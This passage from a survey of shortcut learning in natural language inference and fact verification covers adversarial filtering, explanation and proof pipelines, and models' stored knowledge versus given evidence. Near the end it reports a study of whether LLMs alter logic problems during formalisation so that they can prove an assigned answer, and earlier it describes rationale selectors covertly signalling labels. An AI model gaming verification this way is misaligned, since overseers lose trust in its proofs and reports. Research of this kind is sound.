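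Developers built several tests of common sense, including SWAG, HellaSWAG and WinoGrande, with adversarial filtering, which removes examples that a chosen model can answer too easily. Schwartz and Stanovsky describe the result as an arms race. The first models scored 59% on SWAG and 47% on HellaSWAG, but within a year or two larger models reached 86% and 93%, and developers responded with new datasets and stricter filters.

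Schwartz and Stanovsky argue that filtering training data with ever stronger models eventually defeats its purpose. A stronger filtering model detects subtler patterns, so it removes more examples. In the extreme case, even a fully capable model can't extract any signal from the examples that remain. Balancing every combination of words has the same result. They leave open whether there is a useful point between too little balance and too much, and whether any procedure could find it.

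Even if there were one, they doubt that developers should want it, because balancing also removes useful default assumptions, for example that people are happy to receive a gift. They prefer adding varied contexts, such as negation and sarcasm, letting models abstain, and relying less on large sets of task-specific examples.

They also concede that partial balancing can improve generalisation, and that balancing a fact in general doesn't have to remove it in context. For example, a dataset could stop a model from assuming that Joe Biden is president while still teaching it that he was president in 2022.

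Eisenstein's narrower goal is to remove only the label's correlations with features that don't affect it, which doesn't require full balance. For example, a film review's sentiment shouldn't depend on who the actors are, so removing that correlation removes no evidence. Negation is different because, as Joshi and colleagues point out, the label often does depend on it.

The argument against full balance is sound, but the datasets described here are far from fully balanced. Kaushik and colleagues' edits stop the hypothesis from predicting the label by itself, but the hypothesis and premise together still predict it as well as before. A more immediate problem is the damage Joshi and He measured when a model learns to neglect evidence that workers didn't edit.

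The objection about losing default assumptions also matters less in fact verification. VitaminC includes fictional evidence so that a model will follow the text it is given over facts it has memorised. That would be a drawback in a system meant to judge whether claims are true, but it is the correct behaviour when the label describes only what the evidence shows.

### The price in annotation and in accuracy

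Kaushik and colleagues paid 65 cents per revision and 15 cents per check, and spent $10,778 in total. They kept about 9,000 edited NLI pairs and 2,440 edited reviews, so each usable example cost a little under a dollar. Workers in the pilot spent about four minutes on each NLI edit.

Huang and colleagues cite evidence that writing a new NLI example takes about as long as editing an old one. If so, the same budget could have bought roughly as many ordinary pairs, which would have given better accuracy than the edits on SNLI and at least equal accuracy on MNLI. The edits are worth making mainly for someone who cares how a model responds when the premise changes.

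Contrastive evidence gave a better trade-off in accuracy, but VitaminC required annotators to inspect 305,000 sentences and a team of 70 people to write and review the claims. CrossAug needed no new annotation, though its rewriting model was trained on claims that people had written for another dataset. It lost about as much accuracy on FEVER as VitaminC did and gained about as much on the symmetric set, although the two experiments used different models.

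The 700 symmetric examples that Thorne and Vlachos used took even less work to produce. Huang and colleagues cite a rate of one to three minutes per example for experts writing similar edits, which would put the total at 12 to 35 hours. BERT lost eight points of accuracy on FEVER when it was trained on these examples last, but none when they were mixed with the original data.

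## Systems that must derive the verdict from cited evidence

The remedies so far are meant to teach a model not to use a shortcut that remains available. Another approach splits the system into two stages. The first reads the claim and the evidence and produces a selected passage, a written explanation or a proof, which a person can inspect. The second computes the verdict from that output. If the second stage receives no other input, a word such as "not" in the claim cannot directly affect the verdict.

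The explanation is then faithful, but the verdict may still not depend on the evidence, because the first stage receives the claim's wording and can use a shortcut to select what to pass on.

### Explaining before predicting

In *e-SNLI*, Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers explain the labels of SNLI's sentence pairs, and asked for explanations that would make sense without the pair. In one pair, an adult holds a stick in the premise but walks away "empty-handed" in the hypothesis. The worker explained that holding a stick means using one's hands.

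"e-SNLI: Natural Language Inference with Natural Language Explanations" builds two kinds of model from InferSent. The first predicts the label and then writes an explanation for it. It scored 83.96% on SNLI, about the same as InferSent without explanations. The second writes an explanation first, and a separate classifier predicts the label from the explanation alone. Its best version scored 81.71%, so requiring the label to come from the explanation lowered accuracy by about two points.

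Among the first 100 test examples, counting only those with correct labels, the explain-first model gave correct explanations for about 64%, compared with 35% for the other model. Some of that improvement came from a better explanation generator, since a simpler explain-first model reached only 50%.

Later experiments used stronger models. *NILE* (2020) combines GPT-2, which writes the explanations, with RoBERTa, which chooses the label. Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, used T5, a model from Google, for both stages. They also tested it on two versions of a set of common-sense questions:

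| Source | Test | Label from full input | Label from explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| *NILE* | SNLI | 91.5% | 86.2% |
| *NILE* | MNLI, after training on SNLI | 79.3% | 56.1% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | SNLI | 90.8% | 89.1% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Common sense, three options | 64.8% | 53.5% |
| Wiegreffe and colleagues | Common sense, five options | 55.6% | 45.5% |

The constraint hurt performance far more on MNLI than on SNLI, the opposite of what one would hope from a remedy for SNLI's shortcuts. The explanation generator seems to have worked poorly on unfamiliar text. Human judges accepted about 71 of its first 100 explanations on SNLI but only 23 on MNLI.

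On the common-sense questions, part of the problem is that an explanation may not contain enough information to answer from. One question asks what people eating a hamburger with friends are trying to do, and the human explanation is "Usually a hamburger with friends indicates a good time." T5 chose correctly 90.4% of the time when given the question, the human explanation and the three options, and 84.8% without the question. Its accuracy fell much further, to 53.5%, when generated explanations replaced the human ones, so most of the loss came from the model that generated the explanations. That model had only 7,610 training questions, compared with about 550,000 pairs in SNLI.

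### How an explanation leaks the label

Camburu and colleagues found that a classifier could predict SNLI's labels from the human explanations alone with 96.83% accuracy. Explain-first models need labels to be predictable from explanations, but this also lets them take a shortcut. People tend to explain a neutral label with "just because… doesn't mean", an entailment with "implies" and a contradiction with "cannot". As *NILE* points out, the explanation writer has to infer the label before explaining it, so the second stage only has to recognise the form of the explanation.

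Suppose the model that writes the explanation predicts "contradiction" because the hypothesis contains "nobody". It then produces a sentence of the form "a person cannot do X and Y", and the classifier outputs "contradiction". The shortcut has determined the verdict, but the explanation doesn't mention it.

Camburu and colleagues argued that shortcuts would help models much less with explanations than with labels. In their test, a model that saw only the hypothesis got 66 of 100 labels right but only about seven explanations. However, the second stage of an explain-first model, which predicts the label from the explanation, can get the label right even when the explanation is wrong. One of their models correctly labelled a pair as a contradiction after explaining that a person can't look at "a medical and a book" at the same time, although the hypothesis was about a man eating a sandwich.

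*Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (Hase, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines an explanation as leaking if an observer can predict the model's answer from the explanation alone. With T5 as the observer, about 97% of the human explanations for SNLI leak. Hase and colleagues don't consider leakage a fault in itself, since a good reason usually reveals its conclusion. But it means that an observer's ability to predict the answer from an explanation is poor evidence of the explanation's quality.

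They instead measure how much the explanation helps an observer who already has the input, calculating the gain separately for leaking and non-leaking explanations and averaging the two. If the 97% of explanations that leak raised the observer's accuracy by 10 points and the rest didn't raise it at all, the ordinary average gain would be 9.7 points, but the adjusted one would be 5. Leakage remains a problem for automated scoring. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found that, in an anonymised version of such a test, "explanations" that only named the predicted class beat every real method.

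*NILE* tries to reduce leakage by writing three explanations for every pair, one in favour of each label, and having the second stage choose among them. The form of an explanation no longer reveals the preferred label. With access only to the explanations, the best version scored 88.1% on SNLI and 61.3% on MNLI, better than with one explanation but well below the unconstrained model.

Letting the second stage see the premise and hypothesis as well recovered most of the accuracy (91.1% and 77.1%), but the model could then use an explanation's form merely to identify which label it was scoring, and judge the two sentences itself. To discourage this, *NILE* adds training examples in which the model must score the right explanation above one of the same form taken from another pair. In the two versions tested with and without these examples, adding them lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points on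 SNLI and two to three points on MNLI.

### Selecting a passage

A system can also select part of the evidence instead of writing an explanation. In *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2022) trained one BERT to choose sentences from a passage and another to judge a FEVER claim from those sentences. The pair scored 87.8% on supported and refuted claims, compared with 90.7% for a BERT that read the whole passage.

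Adding a distracting sentence to the passage reversed the two models' ranking. For example, the distractor for the claim "Jennifer Lopez was married" was "Jason Bourne was unmarried". With distractors, the selecting model scored 82.6% and the other model 77.9%. Training the selecting model to skip random Wikipedia sentences raised its score with distractors to 87.0% and left its score without them almost unchanged.

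Selecting evidence helped only when the selector wasn't misled. Chen and colleagues added sentences about unrelated objects to reviews of hotel cleanliness. When the added sentence called a car "clean" or "dirty", the selector picked that word 98.5% of the time. With distractors, accuracy fell from 94.0% to 59.3% for the model that selected evidence and from 99.5% to 79.3% for the model that read everything.

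These tests cover misleading evidence but not misleading claims. A model has to see the claim to judge it, so even if it must select a passage of evidence, it can still rely on phrases in the claim such as "did not". Training on examples with the evidence removed targets that shortcut more directly.

Selection can even create a shortcut that wasn't in the data. The selector and the predictor usually train together to maximise accuracy, so they can develop a code in which the selector's choice of text signals the label. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes how a selector could do this with beer reviews by picking certain colour words from positive reviews and others from negative ones. Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization*, give an example where the selector picks a full stop when a review is positive. Although the full stop contains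 no information about the beer, its selection can reveal the label because the selector has access to the whole review.

A selector can signal its own verdict through the fragments it picks without lowering accuracy, so unchanged accuracy doesn't show that it found good evidence. To prevent this signalling, Liu and colleagues train an attacker to find fragments that push the predictor towards the wrong label. The predictor then learns to treat those fragments as uninformative.

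### A proof in natural logic

*ProoFVer* (Krishna, Riedel and Vlachos, 2021) uses a more restrictive format. The language model BART divides the claim into spans, matches each with a span copied from the evidence, and labels the relation between them with an operator from natural logic, a system for reasoning directly over ordinary sentences. A fixed automaton then reads only the operators, from left to right, and returns the verdict.

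One claim is that the grave digger selected *No Country for Old Men* as the best film of 2007. According to the evidence, the National Board of Review did. The automaton starts in the "supported" state:

| Claim span | Evidence span | Operator | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Country for Old Men | No Country for Old Men | Equivalence | Supported |
| was selected | selected | Equivalence | Supported |
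| as the best of 2007 | as the best of 2007 | Equivalence | Supported |
| by the grave digger | National Board of Review | Alternation | Refuted |

Alternation means that the two spans exclude each other but don't cover every possibility, like "short story" and "novel". If the evidence has a more specific term than the claim, such as "professional association football club" instead of "soccer team", the operator is forward entailment and the claim remains supported. If the spans are unrelated, the operator is independence and the verdict becomes "not enough information". A negation changes "supported" to "refuted", and a second negation changes it back.

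Krishna and colleagues compared ProoFVer with two neural classifiers that don't have to produce a proof. All three received the correct evidence, and the last two columns show their scores after fine-tuning on separate symmetric examples:

| System | FEVER | Symmetric | FEVER, fine-tuned | Symmetric, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProoFVer | 89.1% | 81.7% | 86.4% | 85.9% |
| CorefBERT | 88.3% | 68.5% | 78.8% | 85.5% |
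| KGAT | 86.0% | 65.7% | 76.7% | 84.9% |

ProoFVer also did better on FEVER's test set when the systems had to use retrieved evidence, scoring 79.3% compared with 76.0% for CorefBERT and 74.1% for KGAT. Here the constraint seems to have greatly reduced reliance on the claim's wording without lowering accuracy.

The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because ProoFVer was trained with extra information. FEVER contains no proofs, so Krishna and colleagues generated training proofs automatically using a dictionary of word relations, a paraphrase database, Wikidata and records of how annotators had altered each claim. Without those records, ProoFVer's accuracy on FEVER's development set fell from 80.2% to 58.3%. Some of its 13-point lead on the symmetric set may come from this information or from BART rather than from the constraint. Training an unconstrained BART with the same information would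 help separate these effects.

The proof writer, BART, can also learn the shortcut. The automaton applies the operators correctly, but BART may choose the wrong ones. In the generated training proofs, a negative word in the claim received the negation operator if it had no counterpart in the evidence. BART could learn to assign that operator to "did not" without checking the evidence properly, and the automaton would return "refuted". This could explain part of ProoFVer's seven-point drop from FEVER to the symmetric set, although the symmetric pairs may simply be harder.

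Other errors come from the limits of natural logic. ProoFVer labelled the claim that a song "is mistakenly attributed" to DJ Fresh as supported, because the proof treated "mistakenly attributed to" as following from "is a single by". It gave the same label to a claim that the comedy drama *Psych* is neither a drama nor a comedy, because the two negations cancelled out. An unconstrained classifier could learn to handle such phrases from examples.

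### Deciding span by span or fact by fact

Logical rules have a smaller role in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models* (Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues, 2022). The system divides the hypothesis into spans and uses BERT to compare each one with the whole premise. If any span contradicts the premise, the answer is contradiction. If none does but at least one is neutral, the answer is neutral. Otherwise, the answer is entailment. For example, if the premise describes a man in a wetsuit walking out of the water, a hypothesis that adds "carrying a surfboard" is neutral because of that span alone.

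The system scored 90.3% on SNLI, compared with 90.8% for ordinary BERT. Three earlier systems that applied logic to SNLI scored three to ten points below BERT. Much of their shortfall therefore came from how they implemented the constraint.

It's less clear that the rules removed the shortcut. Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that a word associated with a label can still influence the decision about its span. "Sleeping" can suggest a contradiction just as well in a span as in a full sentence. In an experiment with only 1,000 training examples, a version that also learned from human explanations was six to eight points more accurate than BERT on MNLI, but only 0.3 points more accurate on SNLI's hard examples (59.5% compared with 59.3%). The improvement on MNLI may therefore come more from better use of scarce data than from reduced reliance on hypothesis cues. Product of experts, trained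 on the same 1,000 examples, lowered accuracy on both MNLI and SNLI's hard examples.

Stacey, Minervini and colleagues (2023), in *Atomic Inference for NLI with Generated Facts as Atoms*, divide the premise instead. GPT-3 rewrites it as a list of facts, and a smaller model, DeBERTa, compares each fact with the whole hypothesis. One contradicting fact makes the answer contradiction. Failing that, one fact that entails the hypothesis makes it entailment. The researchers trained the system on ANLI, a difficult NLI dataset, and also tested it on three others. They tried a simpler version that uses the premise's sentences in place of generated facts:

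| System | ANLI | ConTRoL | RTE | WNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DeBERTa | 58.5% | 53.7% | 85.0% | 59.6% |
| Sentences | 59.1% | 53.4% | 83.7% | 53.8% |
| Generated facts | 60.7% | 49.1% | 80.8% | 70.7% |

The fact-based system beat ordinary DeBERTa on ANLI but scored more than four points lower on both ConTRoL and RTE. One likely reason is that it can't combine facts, so it answers "neutral" when a hypothesis follows only from two facts together. GPT-3 might also omit an important fact.

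To reduce such omissions, GPT-3 is given the hypothesis at test time and generates one more fact. This improves accuracy, but it lets GPT-3 tailor the evidence to the hypothesis. Stacey and colleagues left these facts out of training, partly so that DeBERTa couldn't learn to predict the label from GPT-3's phrasing. However, DeBERTa receives the full hypothesis with every fact, so it can still use the original hypothesis-only shortcut.

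### Proofs by large language models

Recent systems ask large language models for proofs that software can check. *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer* (2026) introduces PROOF-R1, which uses reinforcement learning to train models on logic problems written in ordinary language. A conclusion enters the proof only if a solver verifies it. PROOF-R1 improved answer accuracy on three benchmarks with four models.

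That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that requiring a proof leaves accuracy intact. The results count correct answers whether or not their proofs pass the check, so the model can still reach an answer without a valid proof. The gain could also come from the additional training. In these problems the premises are meant to determine the answer, whereas a fact checker often has incomplete evidence.

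Formal checking also doesn't verify the translation from language into logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact checking, calls a valid proof of a mistranslated claim a "confidently wrong certificate". A model could use a shortcut to guess the verdict and then translate the claim or the evidence so that the proof succeeds.

*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tests whether GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 change a logic problem while translating it so that they can prove the answer they were told to prove. It uses 303 problems. In some conditions, the model has to translate a problem and prove its conclusion true, and in a separate run prove the same conclusion false. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs, so if both succeed, the model must have changed the problem in at least one run.

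## Fact checking when the language model already knows the answer

A large language model can often judge a claim without using the evidence or any give-away phrase. It can label "The Eiffel Tower is located in Paris" as supported because it learned that fact in training. Unlike FEVER's give-away phrases, this knowledge isn't tied to one dataset, and it stays useful for as long as the fact is true. A model prevented from using it could therefore lose accuracy in practice as well as on a biased test.

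### Attestation bias

Early evidence of the habit came from natural language inference (NLI). In *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B could tell if one short sentence entails another about the same people or things. In one pair, the premise is "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" and the hypothesis is "George Bush is a politician from Texas". They then replaced the premise's verb phrase with a random one, such as "resided in", so that the hypothesis should no longer follow. Separately, they asked each model whether the hypothesis was true, false or unknown.

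When a model labelled the hypothesis true, it was 1.9 to 2.2 times as likely, depending on the model, to answer wrongly that the random premise entailed it. McKenna and colleagues call this attestation bias, because it favours hypotheses that the models' training text seems to attest. A manual check found that about 10% of the random premises did entail the hypothesis by chance, so some of the answers counted as wrong were correct.

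LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so the bias must come from pretraining. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models*, contrast it with hypothesis-only bias, which a classifier learns from quirks in an NLI dataset. Rebalancing such a dataset wouldn't change what a model had already learned from the rest of the internet.

Stored knowledge can help or hurt. It gives the right answer for "Google bought YouTube" and "Google owns YouTube", because the hypothesis is true and also follows. If the sentences trade places, the hypothesis is still true but no longer follows, since a company can own something it didn't buy. McKenna and colleagues scored the models separately on pairs where memory suggests the right label and pairs where it suggests the wrong one. They repeated the test with placeholders such as "location X" in place of names, which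 makes it hard to look up the remembered fact. The scores run from 0 for guessing to 100 for a perfect classifier:

| Model | Names kept, memory right | Names kept, memory wrong | Names hidden, memory right | Names hidden, memory wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 52.1 | 34.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 67.1 | 18.8 |
| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 58.1 | 46.6 |

Hiding the names works like a debiasing method and has the same tradeoff. LLaMA gained 26 points where its memory was misleading and lost 13 where its memory helped. GPT-3.5 gained only 8 and lost 18. Just telling the models to ignore what they knew changed little.

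Llama3-70B, a newer model, did no better when asked without worked examples. Liu and colleagues found that it scored 81.1 when the label it would give from memory was right and almost 0 when that label was wrong. Their remedy uses this bias by having the model replace the names in each premise and hypothesis with ones that make the premise true, as far as the model can judge. Anything that follows from a true premise is also true, so whether the model judges the new hypothesis true is a reasonable clue to whether it follows. Averaging over about ten rewritten pairs raised the overall score from 36.7 to 50.9. The score rose to 23.8 on pairs where memory had given the wrong label, but fell to 69.6 on pairs where it had given the right one.

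### How much models get right without evidence

Claim-only baselines for BERT required training a new classifier on claims. With a large language model, researchers can leave out the evidence and ask for a verdict. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, did this with five open models on three datasets, keeping only supported and refuted claims. The two largest models scored:

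| Dataset | Qwen3-32B, claim only | Qwen3-32B, with evidence | Llama-3.1-70B, claim only | Llama-3.1-70B, with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 64% | 65% | 58% | 63% |
| FEVEROUS | 64% | 82% | 62% | 82% |
| Climate-FEVER | 82% | 85% | 83% | 84% |

On Climate-FEVER, a set of claims about the climate, the evidence added only one to three points. Stored knowledge is a likely reason, but the labels are also unbalanced. The precision and recall that Bernardelle and colleagues report imply that about 72% of the claims have the same label, so a model could score about 72% by always giving that label. The evidence added equally little on HOVER, but for a different reason. Qwen3 scored only 65% even with the evidence, so it seems to have had little relevant stored knowledge and to have used the evidence poorly.

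All three datasets are older than the models, so the models' training data may include some of the claims and their verdicts. Bernardelle and colleagues acknowledge this and say such leakage is hard to measure.

They also found that evidence can be worse than none if it is hard to find. When they placed the evidence four fifths of the way through unrelated text (an encyclopedia article about llamas), the smaller Qwen2.5-7B scored between 33% and 44% on Climate-FEVER, depending on the length of the text, compared with 75% from the claim alone.

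Language models do less well from memory when claims are newer and more obscure. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) collected language models' answers to questions about misleading posts on Japanese social media and split the answers into claims. Annotators used approved websites to label each claim as of a stated date. Without evidence, GPT-5.1 had an average F1 score of 0.549 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.600, compared with 0.313 for random answers. Given the passage that settled the claim, the two models scored 0.770 and 0.753.

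These scores aren't comparable with Bernardelle and colleagues' accuracies, partly because about a third of the claims have the label "not enough information". That label depends on what the annotators found on the approved websites. A model can't recall the label as it would a fact, and a model that has learned the claim is true will get the label wrong.

Vazhentsev, Marina and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging LLM Parametric Knowledge for Fact Checking Without Retrieval*, treat claim-only accuracy as something to improve. They argue that search-based systems make little use of a model's own knowledge and inherit every search error. Their method, INTRA, trains simple classifiers on the model's internal representations of the claim at several middle layers, then combines their scores.

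Vazhentsev and colleagues measure how often a method rates a random false claim as more doubtful than a random true one, so guessing scores 50%. Averaged over nine datasets, INTRA scored 77.7% with Llama 3.1 8B. The same model matched that score when it could read five search results, but this took about 20 times as much computing. The two methods didn't tie on the other two small models, and across all three INTRA averaged 73.3% compared with 77.5% for search. GPT-4.1 scored 84.0% when simply asked about the claims. They suspect that some of the older datasets have leaked into training data, so the averages may be somewhat too high.

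### Removing the evidence a model cites

A high claim-only score doesn't show that a model ignores evidence when it has some, for the same reason that a hypothesis-only score didn't. *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (Deng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model uses the evidence by taking it away. The model reads a claim and a numbered list of sentences, then returns a verdict and the sentences that justify it. The researchers delete those sentences and ask again. They repeat this four times, each time deleting whatever the model has just cited.

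If the model relied on the cited sentences, it should switch to "not enough information" once they are gone. Deng and colleagues describe models that instead kept their verdict and cited an irrelevant sentence for it, or cited nothing. Their main measure compares accuracy before the first deletion, *a*₀, with accuracy after it, *a*₁, both judged against the original label:

immediate sensitivity = 1 − *a*₁ / *a*₀

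Llama-3.1-8B initially got 83.1% of FEVER claims right. Its sensitivity was 43.8%, meaning that it changed its verdict on that share of those claims after the first deletion. It therefore still gave its original, correct verdict on about 47% of all claims after that deletion, and on about 27% after the fourth. Among the other models tested without fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini had a sensitivity of 54.9% and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had 75.2%.

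Ordinary fine-tuning on FEVER made Llama much more accurate (96.2%) but much less sensitive (10.8%). After four rounds of deletion, the fine-tuned model still gave the original verdict on about 86% of claims. Xu and colleagues report a similar pattern for on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's feedback on the model's own answers. The training improved the answers but made them depend less on the evidence.

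Deng and colleagues attribute the persistence to stored knowledge, which is probably part of the reason, but there are at least two other explanations. The researchers excluded claims labelled "not enough information", so the fine-tuned model never saw an example in which abstaining was right and may have learned that the answer is always one of the other two labels. It could then choose between them partly by the claim's wording, as claim-only classifiers do on FEVER.

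Some of the remaining sentences may also be enough to settle the claim. Deng and colleagues list this as a limitation, because a model that uses such a sentence appears to ignore the evidence.

They offer some evidence from inside the model. As they deleted sentences, the untrained Llama's internal state moved towards its state when given no evidence. On SciFact, the measure of this drift rose only from 0.427 to 0.456. We should also expect some drift from any model, since a prompt with less evidence is more like a prompt with none.

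### Training a model to abstain

Deng and colleagues propose a remedy called Rigorous Evidence Ablation Learning (REAL), which trains the model on two versions of each claim. In the first, the model gets all the sentences and should give the right verdict with the right citations. In the second, the deciding sentences are removed, and the model should answer "not enough information" and cite nothing. For example, it should support "Queen is a British rock band formed in London" when given the sentence that establishes this, and abstain when that sentence is removed, even if it already knows the band well.

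For a claim *c* with sentences *S*, correct verdict *y* and deciding sentences *E*, the loss is

L = −log P(*y*, *E* | *c*, *S*) − log P(NEI, ∅ | *c*, *S* without *E*)

NEI stands for "not enough information" and ∅ for an empty list of citations. If the model gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 in the first version but only 0.1 in the second, the loss, using natural logarithms, is 0.11 + 2.30 = 2.41. Ordinary fine-tuning includes only the first term, so its loss on this claim would already be low. Under REAL, almost all of the loss comes from the second term, which trains the model to abstain.

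The second version does harm if the shortened text still contains good evidence, because the model then learns to abstain when it should answer. FEVER's annotators marked only enough sentences to settle each claim, so the text may contain other sentences that would also settle it. Deng and colleagues therefore had three other language models look for further evidence, and added the sentences that at least two of them picked.

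The shortened text stays on the claim's topic, like the related but insufficient text that worked best for Qiu and colleagues.

### What REAL cost

Deng and colleagues state that the stronger dependence on evidence does "not come at the expense of fact-checking performance". This is true compared with models that had no fine-tuning, the baseline they use, as Llama's accuracy on FEVER rose from 83.1% to 95.7%. But REAL also trains the model on FEVER claims with the correct verdicts, which would raise accuracy even without the second term in the loss.

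Their own ablation table has a better comparison. One row shows the same Llama model, fine-tuned on the same claims with the same additional evidence, but without the examples that teach it to abstain. All the models trained only on FEVER:

| Test set | Accuracy, no fine-tuning | Accuracy, control | Accuracy, REAL | Sensitivity, control | Sensitivity, REAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | 83.1% | 96.1% | 95.7% | 10.8% | 99.1% |
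| SciFact | 82.7% | 91.1% | 89.4% | 14.4% | 92.2% |
| Check-COVID | 83.1% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 13.1% | 92.6% |
| Climate-FEVER | 69.4% | 84.8% | 74.9% | 7.7% | 95.6% |

Learning to abstain lowered scores by 0.4 points on FEVER, about two on SciFact and Check-COVID, and ten on Climate-FEVER. Deng and colleagues used one fixed random seed, so the smallest differences could be noise, but scores fell on all four datasets. Among models trained without the additional evidence, the drop was 1.9 points on FEVER, 2.1 on SciFact, 4.5 on Check-COVID and 7.1 on Climate-FEVER. The extra evidence seems to have reduced the drop on every dataset except Climate-FEVER.

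This is a good trade-off for most purposes. Sensitivity rose by about 80 points or more on every dataset, and few older debiasing methods changed a model's behaviour so much with so small a drawback. The drawback was largest where Bernardelle and colleagues had found that evidence adds least to what models already know. The earlier calculation for incomplete evidence would predict this. Climate-FEVER's evidence consists of isolated sentences from different sources, so models have to fill in more from memory.

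Some of the lost points may not reflect mistakes. Every test claim is labeled "supported" or "refuted", so abstaining always counts as an error, even when the sentences provided don't quite settle the claim. In those cases, REAL may be right to abstain, and the control may be relying on memory.

The citation results suggest that this isn't the whole explanation. Deng and colleagues also report strict accuracy, which requires the model to give the right verdict and cite at least one of the annotated sentences. On Climate-FEVER, strict accuracy was 74.9% for the control and 68.7% for REAL. Right verdicts without such a citation fell from 9.9% to 6.2% of claims, which accounts for less than four of the ten points. The other six are the net drop in right verdicts that did cite an annotated sentence. The control may have cited those sentences without needing them, but a good part of the loss looks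 like over-correction, with REAL abstaining or erring when it had usable evidence.

A high sensitivity also doesn't show how the model uses the evidence it has. A model could learn to abstain when no sentence addresses the claim and otherwise answer from memory. Deleting sentences would never expose this, because deletion only tests whether the model needs evidence to answer. Testing whether the evidence determines the answer requires changing the facts stated in the evidence, as the symmetric test and VitaminC do.

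### When the evidence is false

Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, gave seven models evidence that contradicted what they believed. They first asked each model ten times about claims from fact-checking collections such as PolitiFact and Snopes, without evidence. If the model was right, they showed it false evidence, which GPT-4o had written by swapping names or changing the meaning of the real evidence. If it was wrong, they showed it the real evidence. The table gives the results for four of the models as percentages of all claims:

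| Model | Right without evidence | Still right after false evidence | Wrong without evidence | Still wrong after true evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.2% | 45.1% | 35.8% | 20.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87.7% | 44.7% | 12.3% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 63.5% | 25.3% | 36.5% | 26.6% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.3% | 18.8% | 38.8% | 25.7% |

Qwen3-32B had the most right answers from memory and also lost the most. False evidence overturned about half of its right answers, while true evidence corrected only about a third of its wrong ones. Its results varied widely between runs, so these figures are uncertain. DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash were corrected more often than misled, but the other five models were not. One reason may be that the claims a model gets wrong from memory are also harder to judge from evidence. Size seems to help, since in a separate comparison of four Llama3 models, the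 largest, with 70 billion parameters, had by far the best balance between being corrected and being misled.

Sun and colleagues also tested 3,995 true claims about events in 2024 and 2025 that the models had wrongly rejected. Given accurate evidence, Llama3-8B got only 3% wrong, although it had kept most of its errors on the older claims. Gemini 2.5 Flash still got 74% wrong and Phi-4 75%. Sun and colleagues conclude that models generally accept new information more readily than they revise a wrong belief. But all the new claims are true, so a model that tends to answer "supported" whenever it sees evidence would also do well on them.

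### A shortcut or a second source

Sun and colleagues count it as a failure when false evidence changes a model's verdict. The same behaviour is correct on VitaminC and the symmetric test, which also contain made-up evidence, because the model's task there is to judge what the evidence shows. Sun and colleagues want the model to judge whether the claim is true, and for that the evidence is only one source and may be wrong.

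How far a fact-checking model should trust its memory depends on how reliable the evidence is. Suppose its memory is right about 80% of claims, the evidence points to the right verdict for 95%, and their errors are independent. Memory and evidence will disagree on 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 23% of claims, and the evidence will be right in 19 of every 23 disagreements. If the evidence is right only 70% of the time, they will disagree on 38% of claims, and memory will be right in 24 of every 38. A model trained always to follow the evidence therefore does well with a curated encyclopedia but badly with the open web.

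A model's memory has weaknesses that this calculation leaves out. It goes out of date without warning. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) gives the example of the claim that Argentina's men are football's world champions, which was true from 2022 until the 2026 final. Readers also can't inspect a model's memory. When a model cites an irrelevant sentence for a verdict it remembered, the citation makes the verdict look better supported than it is. Sometimes the user only wants to know what a document says. McKenna and colleagues give the example of an employee asking about a company's rulebook, where an answer based on what other companies do would be wrong.

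Stored knowledge can also influence which evidence the model sees. In one fact-checking system, Llama 3.1 writes an imaginary article about the claim, and the system searches for documents that resemble it. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, had the model write articles that supported the claim, opposed it, or were balanced. Any two of the resulting searches shared only 42% to 56% of their combined documents. The model sometimes refused to write in favour of a claim it judged false, so its stored knowledge could bias the search before the system retrieved any evidence. Even so, the final verdicts stayed fairly stable in this experiment.

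One response is to leave the knowledge out from the start. Cohen (2026), in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, pretrained models on text with the names of people, places and organisations anonymised. The models recalled far fewer facts but often did better when the relevant information was in the prompt, with relative gains of up to 20% to 25% when the evidence was imperfect. McKenna and colleagues saw a similar effect when they hid names at test time. Pretraining this way mainly suits models that will always have documents to read.

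Sun and colleagues instead choose between the model's memory and the evidence for each claim. They ask the model for its verdict five times with the evidence and five times without, and measure how much the probabilities vary. If the answers from memory are clearly more stable, the system uses them. Otherwise it follows the evidence. With Qwen3-32B, this gave the right verdict for 56.8% of claims when the evidence was false and 69.1% when it was true. The average of 63% was only slightly better than the 61.5% from asking the model to judge whether the evidence was correct.

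Getting the same answer from a model repeatedly is weak evidence that the answer is correct. On 34% of the claims in the main experiment, GPT-4o-mini gave the same wrong answer from memory every time.

### The price of abstaining

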